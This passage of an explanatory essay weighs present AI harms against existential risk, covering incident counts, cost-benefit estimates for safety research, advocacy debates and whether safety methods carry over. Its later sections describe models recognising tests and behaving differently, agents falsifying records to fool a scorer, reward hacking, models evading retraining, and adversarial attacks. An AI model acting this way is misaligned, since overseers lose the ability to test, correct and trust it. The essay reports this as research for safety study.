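In most of these cases the software did what its user wanted, so it was aligned in one common sense of the word. The people who made and published the pictures were at fault, along with anyone who built a service to make them.

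Technical work can still prevent some of the harm. Developers can train image models to refuse such requests and remove sexual images from the training data. These safeguards matter most in widely used products. Users of the social network X, for example, reportedly got its chatbot Grok to fill in redacted photographs of women and children from the Epstein files. The safeguards do much less against someone who runs a freely available model on their own computer, because that person can remove them.

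Criminal law is therefore especially important. The Take It Down Act, a US federal law of 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Atherton's list includes two men, in New Jersey and Texas, accused under the act of publishing AI-generated pornography. Both cases were still allegations in August 2026. Shutting down websites helps the people shown on them, but new sites can open. According to the AI Incident Database, San Francisco's city attorney sued 16 such sites in 2024, two years before New York found its 12.

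### How much of the harm research could reduce

Atherton sorted the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 into ten themes. The table groups these themes by what mainly seems to have gone wrong. The grouping is rough because some themes contain several kinds of case.

| What mainly went wrong | Atherton's themes | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone used AI to deceive or abuse people | Scams, political influence, sexual images, other misuse of identity or synthetic media | 76 | 51% |
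| A system gave false, dangerous or unauthorised output, or failed physically | Errors in formal records, chatbots, vehicles and robots, AI agents and cybersecurity | 59 | 40% |
| An institution used AI to make or support a bad decision | Public-sector decisions, employment, pricing and profiling | 13 | 9% |

Technical safety research could help most directly with the middle row. Models that invented fewer legal citations, responded better to suicidal users or stopped when told to would remove the cause of many of these incidents. But 40 per cent is probably too high for this kind of harm, because the theme for AI agents includes criminals who used AI to break into computers, and lawyers could have found the invented citations by looking them up.

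The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses language models to classify the whole database, also found that 51 per cent of incidents were intentional. Research can make deliberate misuse harder, but much of the work falls to police, banks and platforms. For the incidents in the third row, better decisions by the people in charge would help more than better models, as the Dutch case shows.

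These are shares of database entries and don't measure the amount of harm. One entry concerns a name-reading system that skipped graduates at a college ceremony, while another concerns a Taiwanese gang accused of using voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Counting victims instead of entries would probably give more weight to fraud and welfare systems, and less to the faults that technical research is best suited to correct.

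Case reports also can't show what would have happened without AI. Raine might have died anyway, as OpenAI implies, or he might have told his parents. A court can decide whether the company is liable, but its decision won't show whether chatbots increase suicide overall. The databases don't record conversations in which a chatbot persuades someone to call a helpline, so they can't show how common those conversations are. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar groups of users, for instance by giving a randomly chosen half a safer version of a chatbot first.

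A single well-documented case still shows that a failure can happen and gives researchers something specific to fix. To find out how common the failure is, they need information that companies and police forces hold, such as how many conversations involve a crisis and how many face searches lead to an arrest. A duty to report both serious harm and the number of uses would let researchers calculate rates for chatbots too.

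## The case for safety work without the existential-risk claim

Crashes, false debts and dangerous chatbot advice are good reasons to want better AI systems, but they don't by themselves justify paying for research. A tax office can stop making ruinous demands without any new science, and a carmaker may do the research anyway to protect its business. A complete version of the present-harm argument needs three premises:

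1. AI systems already in use cause harm.
2. Research can reduce that harm at an acceptable cost.
3. Companies and existing law will not supply enough of this research.

If all three are true, governments and charities have good reason to pay for more safety research even if AI could never cause a catastrophe.

Few people dispute that AI systems cause harm, and the case for reducing that harm doesn't require them to do more harm than good. Waymo's cars seem to injure far fewer people than human drivers do, but the company still needed to keep them from passing stopped school buses, just as drug companies study the side effects of medicines that save lives.

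Safety research can reduce only some of the harm from present systems. It can help most where the people running a system want it to behave well but don't know how to make it do so, as when a chatbot's safeguards weaken over a long conversation. Deciding whether the research is worth its cost also requires putting a value on the harm it prevents.

### A programme that prevents a few road deaths

US officials put a dollar value on safety using the value of a statistical life. The current figure is $14.2 million, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for inflation and income. The figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk, and the department stresses that it is not the price of any particular life. At this value, 100,000 people would each pay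 $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, or $14.2 million in total to prevent one expected death.

Suppose a research programme on keeping drivers alert while they use driver assistance costs $20 million a year for five years, then prevents five deaths a year for the next ten. At $14.2 million per death prevented, the benefit is $71 million a year. Economists give less weight to later benefits, partly because people could have invested the money in the meantime. At a discount rate of 7 per cent a year, which is high for this purpose, the costs come to about $82 million in today's terms and the benefits to about $356 million. The programme would be worth funding even if it had only a one-in-four chance of success.

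Five deaths a year is a tiny share of US road deaths, but preventing that many may be hard for this programme. NHTSA's whole Autopilot investigation found at least 13 fatal crashes that apparently involved driver misuse, so the programme would probably have to improve several companies' systems. But it would break even by preventing about 1.2 deaths a year, and the calculation leaves out injuries and damage to cars.

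This programme doesn't depend on any view about superintelligence. It does depend on the deaths being ones that carmakers would not have prevented anyway.

### What companies would do anyway

Companies already have strong reasons to prevent crashes. Cruise lost its permission to run driverless cars in California. In the Key Largo case, a jury awarded Naibel Benavides's estate $19.5 million in compensation from Tesla, which is more than the official value of a life even before punitive damages. A taxi company also needs passengers to trust it. These pressures probably explain part of Waymo's good record, and they weaken the case for public spending on problems that companies can fix themselves.

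But a company expects to pay much less than $19.5 million for each death if most families don't sue or don't win. If one family in four won that amount, the company would pay about $4.9 million per death on average, roughly a third of the official value. The Key Largo verdict also came six years after the crash. Some victims have even less protection. Someone arrested after a false face match may never learn that police used the software, and Dutch parents could not choose a different tax authority.

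Another problem with research is that competitors can benefit from it without paying. Suppose a project costs $30 million and would help five carmakers of equal size prevent deaths valued at $71 million in total. Even if the law made each company pay in full for every death it caused, each would save only about $14 million. None would fund the project alone, although the five together would gain $41 million. They could share the cost, but that requires cooperation among rivals who would each prefer the others to pay.

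Liability also stops deterring further harm once the damages exceed what the company is worth. A company worth $1 trillion could pay $14.2 million each for about 70,000 deaths, but it could not pay for any more. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) says that AI companies' decisions have huge effects on other people, and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. He asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research.

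These gaps are good reasons for public action, though sometimes better enforcement would do more than research. Public research money is most useful for things that no single company has much reason to provide, such as shared test methods and records of failures. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) also recommends investing in freely available tools for inspecting and monitoring AI systems, which would help regulators and small developers. A public programme that only repeated Waymo's existing work would save very few lives, however valuable each one is.

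### A small chance of catastrophe

The same method can assess research on preventing disasters that have never happened. Suppose AI has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that kills all 330 million people in the United States in ten years' time, and a research programme lowers that chance by a hundredth, from 0.1 to 0.099 per cent.

Reduction in each person's risk: 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

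Expected deaths prevented: 330,000,000 × 0.00001 = 3,300.

Value: 3,300 × $14.2 million ≈ $46.9 billion.

That is $142 per person, as in the example above. Discounting over ten years at 7 per cent reduces the total to about $24 billion. If the catastrophe would kill only a tenth of the population, the programme would be worth about $2.4 billion.

The calculation leaves out future generations and everyone outside the United States. Its conclusion also holds at a low p(doom). The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 study gave a median estimate of 0.12 per cent by 2100, which is about 0.016 per cent per decade if spread evenly. If the catastrophe would kill everyone in the country, reducing even that risk by a hundredth would be worth almost $4 billion.

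This calculation doesn't entirely avoid the existential-risk claim. If the catastrophe is human extinction, anyone who accepts the result thinks the risk is large enough to act on, which is a weak form of the claim. They don't have to think extinction is likely, or care about people who haven't been born. Someone who thinks AI could cause a very deadly national disaster, but not one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, can use the calculation without accepting the claim at all.

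The argument's weak point is its assumption that research removes a hundredth of the risk. Nobody can observe the chance of a catastrophe falling from 0.1 to 0.099 per cent, whereas engineers can count crashes before and after a change to a car. If the research removes a ten-thousandth of the risk, it is worth about $240 million. If it removes a millionth, it is worth $2.4 million, which would fund a small laboratory only briefly. The research could also increase the risk, for instance by making a dangerous system seem safe enough to release.

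### Cost-benefit analysis on a larger scale

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley made a similar argument about nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They wanted a case for government spending that didn't rely on longtermism, the view that making the distant future go well is especially important. One longtermist argument is that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because future generations would never exist. Shulman and Thornley object that many voters don't believe this, and that the argument would justify extreme sacrifices today for minuscule reductions in risk. No democratic government, they say, could impose such sacrifices for long.

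They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using published estimates, mostly by Toby Ord, they put the chance of such an event from these three sources at 17 per cent over the next century, or about 1.85 per cent over ten years. They recommend measures including better protective equipment, early detection of new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the measures to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

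That reduction would prevent about 181,500 expected deaths in the United States. Shulman and Thornley value each life at only $7 million, the bottom of the official range in 2021, and discount at 7 per cent. The benefit still comes to at least $646 billion. With the current value of $14.2 million per life, it would be about $1.3 trillion. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the measures pass the test even if only their benefits are counted.

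The result depends heavily on the 0.1 points, a figure Shulman and Thornley acknowledge they don't have room to defend fully. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit the evidence, and judge that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their most cautious assumptions, the measures would cost more than they were worth if the true figure were below about 0.06 points. AI safety and governance make up at most $10 billion of the total cost. Most of the money would go on preventing pandemics, which they think is worthwhile even if it only stops another Covid-19. The overall result is therefore weak evidence about the value of AI research in particular.

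Jones considers AI alone. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. In his baseline case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations.

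On these assumptions, optimal spending in Jones's model is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent, but in a third of the simulations it was zero. It is also zero if the initial risk is 0.1 per cent and everything else stays at the baseline.

The 15.8 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with Jones's own value for a life. He puts GDP at about $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8 per cent of it for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent, a reduction worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The March 2025 version of the paper appears to count only one year's cost for ten years of spending. If so, with the full cost counted, the first dollar spent in the baseline case would yield only about 40 cents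 of benefit, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

This doesn't affect Jones's simpler point that, at $10 million per life, removing the whole of a 1 per cent risk would be worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. The real difficulty is estimating how much of the risk spending can remove, and the two papers' assumptions about this are very different. Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion, about 1.4 per cent of a year's GDP, would remove at least a twentieth of the risk. In Jones's baseline, the same amount would remove about a two-hundredth.

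This difference decides whether the 0.1 per cent example above is a good investment. Removing a hundredth of that risk was worth about $24 billion. It would cost about $74 billion at Shulman and Thornley's cautious rate, about $15 billion at the rate they consider more realistic, and about $800 billion at Jones's rate. These rates are only a rough guide to AI research, because Shulman and Thornley's mostly cover measures other than AI research and Jones chose his for illustration. But they show that someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can reasonably reject a research programme if they doubt it would achieve much.

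Governments don't always apply this kind of analysis, even when the evidence is much better. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced in a rule on gas turbines that it would stop assigning a dollar value to the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. Mother Jones' *Trump's EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries foul* (2026), which strongly criticizes the decision, reports that the agency considered those benefits too uncertain. Decades of studies link air pollution to deaths. If uncertainty is a reason to count the benefits of preventing those deaths as zero, research to prevent an AI catastrophe could not pass the same analysis.

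### Whether to mention extinction

People who want more safety research disagree about which of these arguments to use in public. *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x risk*, a post by Neel Nanda for the effective altruism (EA) movement, recommends talking about extinction directly. Nanda works on AI safety and had recently joined Anthropic when he wrote it. He thinks a 1 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction within his lifetime is enough to justify working on the problem, and his own estimate was 10 to 20 per cent.

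Nanda wants introductions to the movement to leave out most of the moral philosophy about future generations. He cares more about people alive today than about people in the distant future, but says this makes almost no difference to what he should do. He compares the argument to ordinary engineering, where people expect bridges and aeroplanes to have much less than a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster.

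Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, agreed that people should be explicit about extinction and that the case for preventing it doesn't depend on longtermism. He had used the phrase "existential safety" in a 2020 research agenda because he thought "AI safety" could serve as a euphemism. His condition was that the message must not encourage extreme actions in the name of preventing extinction.

An early commenter on Nanda's post objected that it isn't enough for a problem to be important, because people also need a good plan for reducing the 1 per cent risk. The commenter pointed out that many people in the field doubt whether most alignment research reduces the risk, and that some think careless work could increase it. Someone who already works on factory farming can also reply that their problem is important and neglected. Another commenter thought that longtermism might be necessary to rank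 AI above such problems. Nanda replied that most of these disagreements are about facts rather than values.

Kasirzadeh prefers to build policy on failures people can already observe. Lawmakers then don't have to decide which superintelligence scenarios are realistic, and companies have to meet measurable standards instead of making vague promises about doomsday. She notes that societies may never agree on the probability of extinction but can still agree that self-driving cars should obey speed limits. She answers the objection that fixes for today's systems won't work on a superintelligence by arguing that safety engineering has always developed in small steps, as aircraft inspection did.

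Nanda's argument is unlikely to persuade someone who puts the existential risk at one in a million. Kasirzadeh's can persuade that person to support crash reporting or better chatbots, but it gives no reason to fund work useful only for systems far beyond today's. An advocate who wants both kinds of work will probably need both arguments.

Using an argument that isn't your main reason can look dishonest, and critics have accused people who warn of extinction of doing this. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Sætra and Danaher (2023) report in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* that the computer scientist Joanna Bryson called it "openly regulatory interference", meaning that its real purpose was to influence regulation in the signatories' favour. Conversely,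 someone who cares mainly about extinction could be accused of talking only about car crashes because they sound more respectable.

If an advocate would still support the measure after learning that AI could never cause extinction, the present-harm argument is one of their real reasons, even if it isn't the strongest. If they would lose interest, they are misleading people who support the measure for its stated purpose. Those people may feel deceived when the advocate later proposes extending it, and may trust the next proposal less. The simplest way to avoid this is to state both reasons. Shulman and Thornley do so by openly advising longtermists to support policies that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and explaining why longtermists should want them.

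### Agreement for different reasons

Advocates can cooperate without agreeing on their reasons. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow a term from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do while leaving their disagreement about why unresolved. They mention the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement that such agreements made possible. Countries could accept the same list of rights without settling what gives people those rights.

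Stix and Maas give two conditions for using this approach. The underlying disagreement must be hard to resolve, either because nobody can settle it soon or because people lack the time to work through it. Both sides must also want to address an urgent practical problem. The dispute about AI seems to meet both conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics and worried experts still disagreed widely after long discussion, and companies are already giving AI agents access to email and payments.

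Stix and Maas also use history to argue that divided experts have less influence. They say that nanotechnology researchers missed an opportunity in the early 2000s, when a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley came to define the field. In contrast, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to a common set of policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited those systems. Their third example is the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. These three cases are suggestive, but they can't show how much unity contributed to success, and the missile treaty also needed two governments that saw an advantage in signing it.

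One possible agreement is to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Shulman and Thornley include such a commitment among their measures against nuclear war. In *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, Ashby considers the lack of an international agreement on AI in nuclear weapons a continuing threat. A person could support such an agreement because they fear superintelligence or because software makes mistakes.

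Sætra and Danaher hope ordinary risk management can help the two sides talk. They point out that a chemical company can plan both for spills this year and for a long-term threat to its whole business. It can accept each risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. Someone could therefore acknowledge a small risk of extinction and accept it for now, while supporting strict rules on bias. But Sætra and Danaher doubt this would satisfy every critic. The linguist Emily Bender, for example, has said that people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harm. Sætra and Danaher see only a slim chance of a temporary truce with such critics, perhaps on audits and bans on military uses of AI.

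Agreements of this kind can also break down over details. Two groups might campaign together for a law that requires audits of AI systems and not notice that they want different audits until the government sets a budget. If it could afford only twenty auditors, one group would want them to check welfare software for discrimination, while the other would want them to test the most advanced models for deception.

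### What each measure requires people to believe

The table lists six measures in rough order of how much someone has to believe about future AI to support them.

| Measure | What a supporter needs to believe | Law or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Crash reporting | Automated cars sometimes hurt people, and others can learn from the reports | NHTSA's requirement that companies report crashes |
| Incident reporting for other AI | Other AI systems cause harm that nobody counts reliably | Kasirzadeh's proposal for a confidential database of near misses, like the one in aviation |
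| Audits | Companies overlook or hide faults that outsiders would find | Kasirzadeh's proposal for expert bodies that examine models and publish advice |
| Alignment research | Misbehaviour in present systems is costly enough to study, or the results will help to prevent a catastrophe that has at least a small chance of happening | The US National Science Foundation's $20 million in grants for AI safety research |
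| A pause in developing more powerful AI | The next systems may be much more dangerous, and people would use the extra time to make them safer | The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked for a temporary halt |
| A ban on superintelligence | Superintelligence would be too dangerous to build with any method likely to be available | The international treaty proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares |

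People can support the first three measures without expecting a catastrophe. The measures would also help those who fear one, because reports and audits might reveal early signs of a larger problem.

Whether alignment research depends on the existential-risk claim varies by project. A method that stops an agent from lying to its user about a return label is useful today. The case for research on supervising a system much cleverer than any human depends on the chance of catastrophe and, if the experiments use present models, on the results carrying over to such a system.

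Present harm can justify stopping a particular product, as California did with Cruise, but it is a poor reason to stop all development of more powerful AI, because a pause would leave today's chatbots and face-recognition systems in use. Supporters of a pause must believe there is some chance of greater danger to come, although perhaps a smaller chance than people assume. If a one-year pause cost 1 per cent of US GDP, or about $850 per person, it would be worthwhile if it lowered each person's chance of dying by 0.006 percentage points. A pause that removed a tenth of the risk of death from AI would do that if the risk was at least 0.06 per cent. If the pause cost 10 per cent of GDP, the risk would have to be at least 0.6 per cent.

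Those thresholds are low, but a pause might remove much less than a tenth of the risk, especially if developers in other countries continued. It would also delay any medical advances and safer cars that AI might bring, and people they could have saved would die in the meantime. A permanent ban would give up those benefits for good, so its supporters must believe that the danger is much greater or that nobody will ever learn to control it. Jones found in earlier work, summarised in his 2025 paper, that if AI reduced mortality, it could be worth accepting a fairly large one-time risk that it would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk is far too large to accept.

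## Whether work on present systems carries over to more capable ones

Nobody can yet test whether a safety method developed on present systems will carry over to far more capable ones. But researchers can check how earlier methods fared as AI improved, and ask whether the failures they fear are the same kind as those they can study now.

### What safety researchers study

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed published papers to find out whether AI safety research is mainly about existential risk. They searched two large academic indexes for work on AI whose title, abstract or keywords contained a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The search closed on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers. They added 117 more by following citations from 11 influential papers. They then discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive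 or applied only to one narrow field, which left 383.

The table lists the eight types of risk these papers address, from the most to the least common.

| Type of risk | What the research tries to do |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Keep a system accurate when its inputs are corrupted or its training labels are wrong |
| Lack of monitoring | Explain how a system reaches its outputs, and detect ethical or privacy violations |
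| System misspecification | Get the requirements right, and update a model when they change |
| Lack of control enforcement | Make a system's goals match what people want |
| Unsafe exploration | Let a system learn by trial and error without dangerous trials |
| Adversarial attacks | Resist inputs or training data that someone has altered to cause mistakes |
| Non-stationary distributions | Keep a system safe when conditions change |
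| Undesirable behaviour | Work out when an agent would tamper with its own rewards or resist correction |

The few papers that discuss existential risk directly are in the review's smallest category. Most of the others concern faults that matter to anyone who uses a classifier or a robot, and several categories overlap with the five accident problems that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016. Kasirzadeh has complained that a narrow focus on extinction sidelines the engineers who fix today's brittle systems, and the review shows that there are many of them.

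However, the search terms made this result more likely, because "robust" is a common word in machine learning and often means only that a classifier copes with messy data. Counting all such work as safety research depends on accepting the broad definition that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh set out to defend. They acknowledge that they also left out most preprints and company research, along with online forums such as the AI Alignment Forum, where people worried about superintelligence publish much of their work.

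A paper's topic doesn't reveal its author's motives. The review of 383 papers includes research on learning from human feedback, which Christiano and Amodei helped to develop while thinking about much more advanced systems. The review therefore shows that a lot of safety research makes sense without the existential-risk claim, but it can't show how many of the researchers reject that claim.

The review gives little evidence about whether work on present systems carries over to more capable ones. About a tenth of the papers prove something about an algorithm, often without testing it, and many others test learning agents only in simulation. Relatively few test robots or other physical systems in the real world. Researchers often don't know how well a method would work outside the laboratory today, let alone on a superintelligence.

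### Two research communities

Methods spread partly through people who work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined co-authorship at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics. By their keywords, 45 per cent of the papers were purely about safety, 46 per cent were purely about ethics, and only 9.5 per cent mixed the two.

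Their main finding is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community. That figure seems to leave out everyone who had worked on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 per cent of safety authors' collaborations were with other safety authors, and 68.2 per cent of ethics authors' were with other ethics authors. If these authors collaborated only with one another, there would be about 2.77 links within safety and 2.14 within ethics for every link between the two:

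(2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 83.1%

This matches the published figure without counting any collaborations with mixed authors. Mixed authors made up 51 per cent of the people in the analysis, which covered only those with at least two papers, so the 83.1 per cent describes the half of the field that had kept to one subject. Within that half the divide is real, since pairing the same authors at random would keep only about 50 per cent of collaborations inside one community.

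Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the safety and ethics communities depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two communities. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the share was still 52.9 per cent, so most of this dependence comes from a few very prolific authors, a pattern common in science.

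Roytburg and Miller point out that ethics researchers who want transparency and safety researchers who study interpretability are both trying to understand opaque models. They suggest using interpretability tools to audit models for bias, which people can do without ever meeting the tools' inventors. If that works, research that began with fears about superintelligence will have helped with present harm, so carry-over can run in both directions.

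### Christiano and Casper in 2022

Paul Christiano ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI before founding the non-profit Alignment Research Center. In late 2022 he published a short essay arguing that alignment is distinct from its near-term applications. He worried that companies would use alignment methods to make chatbots extremely cautious and inoffensive, and that people who found those chatbots frustrating would turn against alignment itself. He still thought that trying the methods on existing systems could help avoid an AI takeover later.

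Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, agreed about the possible backlash but thought it was a mistake to treat the two kinds of work as separate. Harm from present systems matters in itself, he wrote, and people who work on it should be allies. He also found it very hard to imagine society making today's AI go well without developing tools and policies that would be useful when the stakes were higher. Safe self-driving cars, for example, would require better robustness, reliability and anomaly detection. Good recommender systems would require better ways to distinguish what people want from what they seem to want. Laws against discriminatory AI would create definitions of harm and a bureaucracy that could later obstruct the release of more dangerous systems.

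Christiano agreed with most of this, but he didn't want people to support his work because they had misunderstood it. ARC was then studying how to detect when a model produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal internal reason. Anyone who thought this was meant to prevent car crashes would find many of his technical decisions strange, and ought to ask why ARC wasn't finding out which failures matter most in cars and fixing those. If the misunderstanding made them enthusiastic instead, he would consider that support somewhat dishonest. He also expected rules for catastrophic risk to look very different from rules on discrimination or autonomous weapons.

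Casper struggled to think of a tool that could find hidden misalignment in a superintelligence but would be useless for a car. He argued that any misaligned model must have some inputs that make it behave badly, and that finding them is like finding any other bug.

Christiano described two problems that he thought cars were unlikely to have. First, a system might understand the world in an unfamiliar way and, when questioned, give the answer a person would give instead of the true one. Engineers can check a car's answers against what happened on the road, but people might have no way to check the answers of a much more capable system. Second, a system might recognise an evaluation, behave well during it, and behave differently when it is free to act. He accepted that adversarial training, in which engineers search for inputs that cause failures and train on them, had a much more plausible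 connection to ordinary reliability. He also hoped ARC's methods would be useful more widely.

### Unable or unwilling

Another participant explained that a self-driving car crashes because it can't drive safely, while the system Christiano fears could behave safely but doesn't. In Tempe, Uber's software did not correctly predict Elaine Herzberg's path, so even a perfect lie detector would have found no hidden prediction that could have saved her.

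Engineers can find out whether a self-driving car fails to handle cyclists at night by testing it with more cyclists at night. But if a system misbehaves only when it correctly judges that nobody is checking, more tests won't reveal the problem. Making the system more capable should reduce the first kind of failure and might make the second harder to detect.

The same technique can still help with both. The discussion turned to a method that Collin Burns and co-authors published in 2022 for finding out what a language model represents as true. Researchers give the model a statement and its negation, then train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity. The probe estimates the probability that each version is true, p⁺ for the statement and p⁻ for the negation. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

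(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should. The second term penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the total is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, but if both are 0.5, it is 0.25.

Nothing in the formula is specific to truth, so the probe could detect any property that reverses when someone negates the statement. Making such probes more reliable in general might therefore also help people who monitor driving software. But adding conditions that only truth satisfies would probably help only with systems that represent truth. Casper accepted that this distinction was useful, though he wanted to emphasise the connections between applications.

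The second of Christiano's problems is much less hypothetical than it was in 2022. Frontier models can now often distinguish tests from real use, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack experimented with falsifying their records to fool a scorer. Research on detecting systems that behave well only when observed is therefore useful today, even to someone who rejects the existential-risk claim. But it is mostly useful for chatbots and agents, so Christiano's point about cars still looks right.

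### When a method gives false security

Safety methods that carry over only partly to more capable systems may be worse than ones that don't carry over at all. In their 2020 agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), Andrew Critch and David Krueger warned that methods which fail to generalise can give people a false sense of security.

Suppose a new system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if a company releases it, and a working safeguard would lower that to 1 per cent. Without any safeguard, the company is cautious and has only a 20 per cent chance of releasing the system, so the overall risk is 2 per cent. With a safeguard that worked on earlier systems, the company feels confident and releases it for certain. If q is the probability that the safeguard carries over, the risk is then:

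1% × q + 10% × (1 − q) = 10% − 9% × q

The risk is below 2 per cent only if q, the chance that the safeguard works, is more than about 89 per cent. A safeguard with a 75 per cent chance of working would raise the risk from 2 to 3.25 per cent if the company released the system only because of it. If the company would have released the system anyway, the same safeguard would lower the risk from 10 to 3.25 per cent.

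The danger therefore depends heavily on how far people rely on the method when deciding what to release. A company can reduce the danger by retesting the safeguard on each new system. Retesting works well for faults like those in cars, but less well for a system that can recognise the test.

### Robustness to attack

Research on adversarial attacks gives some reason to expect problems to carry over better than solutions. An attacker can often make an image classifier fail by changing a picture so slightly that people don't notice. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine new defences from a leading machine-learning conference. They designed attacks for each defence and defeated six completely and one partly. Those defences did not carry over even to new attacks on the same kind of system.

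Greater ability doesn't remove the weakness. The program KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and co-authors trained an adversary that beat it in more than 97 per cent of games. The adversary plays badly by ordinary standards and wins by luring KataGo into blunders that a human would avoid. Gleave and others later tested several defences. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained adversaries defeated all of them.

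People who work on robustness are therefore probably right that the problem will outlast today's models. The experiments also give reason to doubt that a superhuman system will be competent in every situation, though both people who fear such a system and people who would rely on it sometimes assume this. The experiments give much less reason to expect that a defence developed now will protect a later system.

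### Learning from human feedback

Learning from human feedback is the best example of a method that did carry over to more capable systems. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people compare only about 900 pairs of short video clips and choose the better clip in each pair. A second model learned to predict people's choices and supplied the reward, so nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip.

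Five years later OpenAI used the same basic method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People preferred its answers to GPT-3's even when the InstructGPT model was about a hundredth of the size. A technique developed on toy problems had become a standard part of training commercial chatbots, so the 2017 research was far more valuable than its use on simulated robots suggested.

The method's main weakness, reward hacking, also carried over. In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to move between the object and the camera, so that the hand only appeared to be holding it. In 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users excessively. In both cases, the system exploited scores given by human judges.

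Christiano now worries about a more serious version of this weakness. Developers can penalise bad behaviour in training, but a model may learn to avoid the penalty instead of the behaviour. He thinks evidence from the last few years has made this look more likely. A very capable system that learned this would have a reason to stop people from discovering what it had done and retraining it. The success of human feedback so far therefore doesn't show that the method will remain safe once people can no longer judge the results.

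### Looking inside a model

Interpretability research could help with that problem, because it examines what happens inside a model instead of only judging its outputs. But its tools can also mislead people. One early tool, the saliency map, highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced a classifier's decision. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and co-authors replaced the numbers a classifier had learned with random ones and found that some kinds of saliency map barely changed. Those maps could not have shown what the classifier had learned, however convincing they looked. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh include these checks among the most influential work on monitoring.

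The maps were a poor tool, but the tests used to check them are still useful. A researcher can try any new interpretability method on a model whose inner workings are known, or on one that has been deliberately scrambled. If the method fails in such a simple case, its results are no reason to feel reassured about a superintelligence.

Newer methods don't always carry over even between present models, as the experiments that altered test recognition showed. The classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on internal activity missed so many false reports that it can't show that a present agent is honest, let alone a much more capable one.

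### Safety cases from older industries

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring operators of offshore platforms to write one after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. This puts the burden of proof on the operator rather than the inspector. Several researchers want AI companies to write safety cases for their most powerful models.

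The safety case format can be used for a system of any ability, but the evidence in it may not last. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and co-authors described four arguments a developer could make. The developer could argue that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that it is strong enough but controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that other AI systems vouch for it and people have good reason to trust those systems.

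The argument that a system is too weak to be dangerous is the easiest to test. The International AI Safety Report relied on a similar argument in February 2026 when it judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. Once a system is capable enough to be dangerous, the developer has to argue instead that its controls are sufficient or that the system is trustworthy. Either claim is much harder to show if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test.

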